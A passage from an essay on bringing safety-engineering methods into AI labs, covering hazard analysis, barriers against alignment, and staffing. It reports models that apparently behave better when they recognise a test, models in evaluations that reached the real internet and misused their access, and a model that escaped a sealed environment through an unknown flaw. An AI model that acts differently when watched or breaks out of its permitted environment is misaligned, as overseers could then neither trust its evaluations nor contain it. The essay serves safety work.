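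The objection is much weaker inside a lab. A test environment has an owner, a purpose and a list of permissions, and so does an agent that works on the company's own code. The operational design domain of a hacking test might fit on one page that lists the permitted mock systems and tools and rules out internet access. Every incident described above happened during evaluations or internal use, where a lab could have written such a page.

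Frequent releases are a more practical difficulty, since an analysis takes time and a new model may behave differently. However, much of the STPA diagram would still apply to a new model, because the auditors, tools and permissions change less often. Anthropic also made time when it had to. It froze changes to its training environments for a month and paused outside hacking evaluations after the July disclosures.

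#### Models that recognise a test

No emergency brake behaves better because it has noticed that it is on a test track. A language model might. Suppose a model takes an unsafe action in 1% of the tasks it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, the testers will measure

0.05 × 1% = 0.05%,

or 1 unsafe action in 2,000 tests, when the true rate is 20 times as high. Running more tests would only give a more precise wrong answer. The usual statistical methods of safety engineering assume that the tested item behaves the same way in service, so an engineer who applied them here could be badly misled. An alignment researcher would be more likely to question that assumption.

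A model can also do harm by making the opposite mistake and believing too readily that it is in a test. This may have happened in the July incidents, where Anthropic suspects that the models explained away signs that they had reached the real internet and kept treating it as part of an exercise.

#### Better models or better barriers?

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They regard aligning opaque models as intractable and want engineers to put independent checks around them, though they concede that checking a language model's work will often take more AI. They also considered the gravest threats remote because they thought current technology was far from real intelligence, and that judgement looks much less secure a year later.

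Their preference for barriers can be tested with a simple formula. In an evaluation,

chance of harm = chance that the model gets outside × chance that it then misuses its access.

In AISI's runs, the internet was on, so the chance that the model could reach outside the test environment was 1. The chance that it misbehaved was 9 ÷ 43, or about 21%, and the chance of harm is the product of the two. If a sealed environment leaked once in 100 runs, the chance of harm would fall to about 0.2%. To get the same result with the internet on, developers would have to make the model about 100 times less likely to misbehave. For this kind of test, better barriers are probably the quicker improvement.

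The calculation changes for an agent that needs the web to do its job. It can't be sealed off, so a lab has to rely mainly on better behaviour and live monitoring. The 21% figure also comes from a hacking test of one model without its usual safeguards, and the 1 in 100 figure would be too optimistic for a model that looks for leaks. OpenAI has disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. A lab that neglected alignment and relied on barriers would depend on its engineers finding such flaws before its models do.

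### Four ways to add the missing skills

No study has compared staffing arrangements at AI labs, so the choice has to rest on these incidents and on experience in other industries.

| Option | What the lab gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hire dedicated safety engineers | People whose job is to search for hazards and learn from incidents | They may not know how models fail, or may lack the authority to delay anything |
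| Pair a safety engineer with an ML researcher on one system | Both kinds of knowledge in the same conversation | The pair covers only one system and may come to share its team's deadlines |
| Use outside assessors | Reviewers who don't depend on the lab's managers | They see only what the lab shows them, and their own tests can cause harm |
| Train existing staff | Many people who can spot a hazard early | A short course doesn't prepare anyone to lead an analysis, and adds no independence |

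Pairing a safety engineer with an ML researcher seems the best way to start, and a lab's evaluations would be a good first subject for the pair. The safety engineer would ask what the outside partner assumes about the network. The ML researcher would know that a model may respond to an impossible task by looking for another way in, which is why Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution.

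The amount of work involved is a poor reason to refuse. Google's trial took at most ten person-months, about as much work as 150 engineers do in a day and a half. Finding the right people may be harder, since no one knows how many safety engineers also understand language models, but Mylius's proposal needs only one or two.

The pair would still need an ally outside its team. In Mylius's first scenario, security staff see the danger but can't stop the work. A lab could authorize someone who isn't responsible for the release date to halt an evaluation, and the person who provides assurance under the EU code would be a natural choice. Without someone in that role, a safety engineer could end up documenting hazards that managers have already decided to accept.

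Safety training suits the much larger number of people who own training environments or review warnings. They need to recognise when a safeguard depends on an unchecked assumption and know whom to tell, without having to run an STPA hazard analysis themselves. Outside assessors remain useful for questions that a lab has reasons not to ask, provided that someone has also examined the assessors' test environments.

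A lab could find out fairly cheaply whether the pair was worth hiring. It could choose an internal system that has had several near misses, withhold the records of them from the pair, and ask both the pair and an equally experienced team of its own staff to list what could go wrong. Reviewers who didn't know which team wrote which list would count how many of the near misses each had predicted and judge how serious the other problems listed were. If the pair did no better than the lab's own staff, the lab would have lost a few months of two people's time and could reasonably spend the money on more security engineers or alignment researchers.
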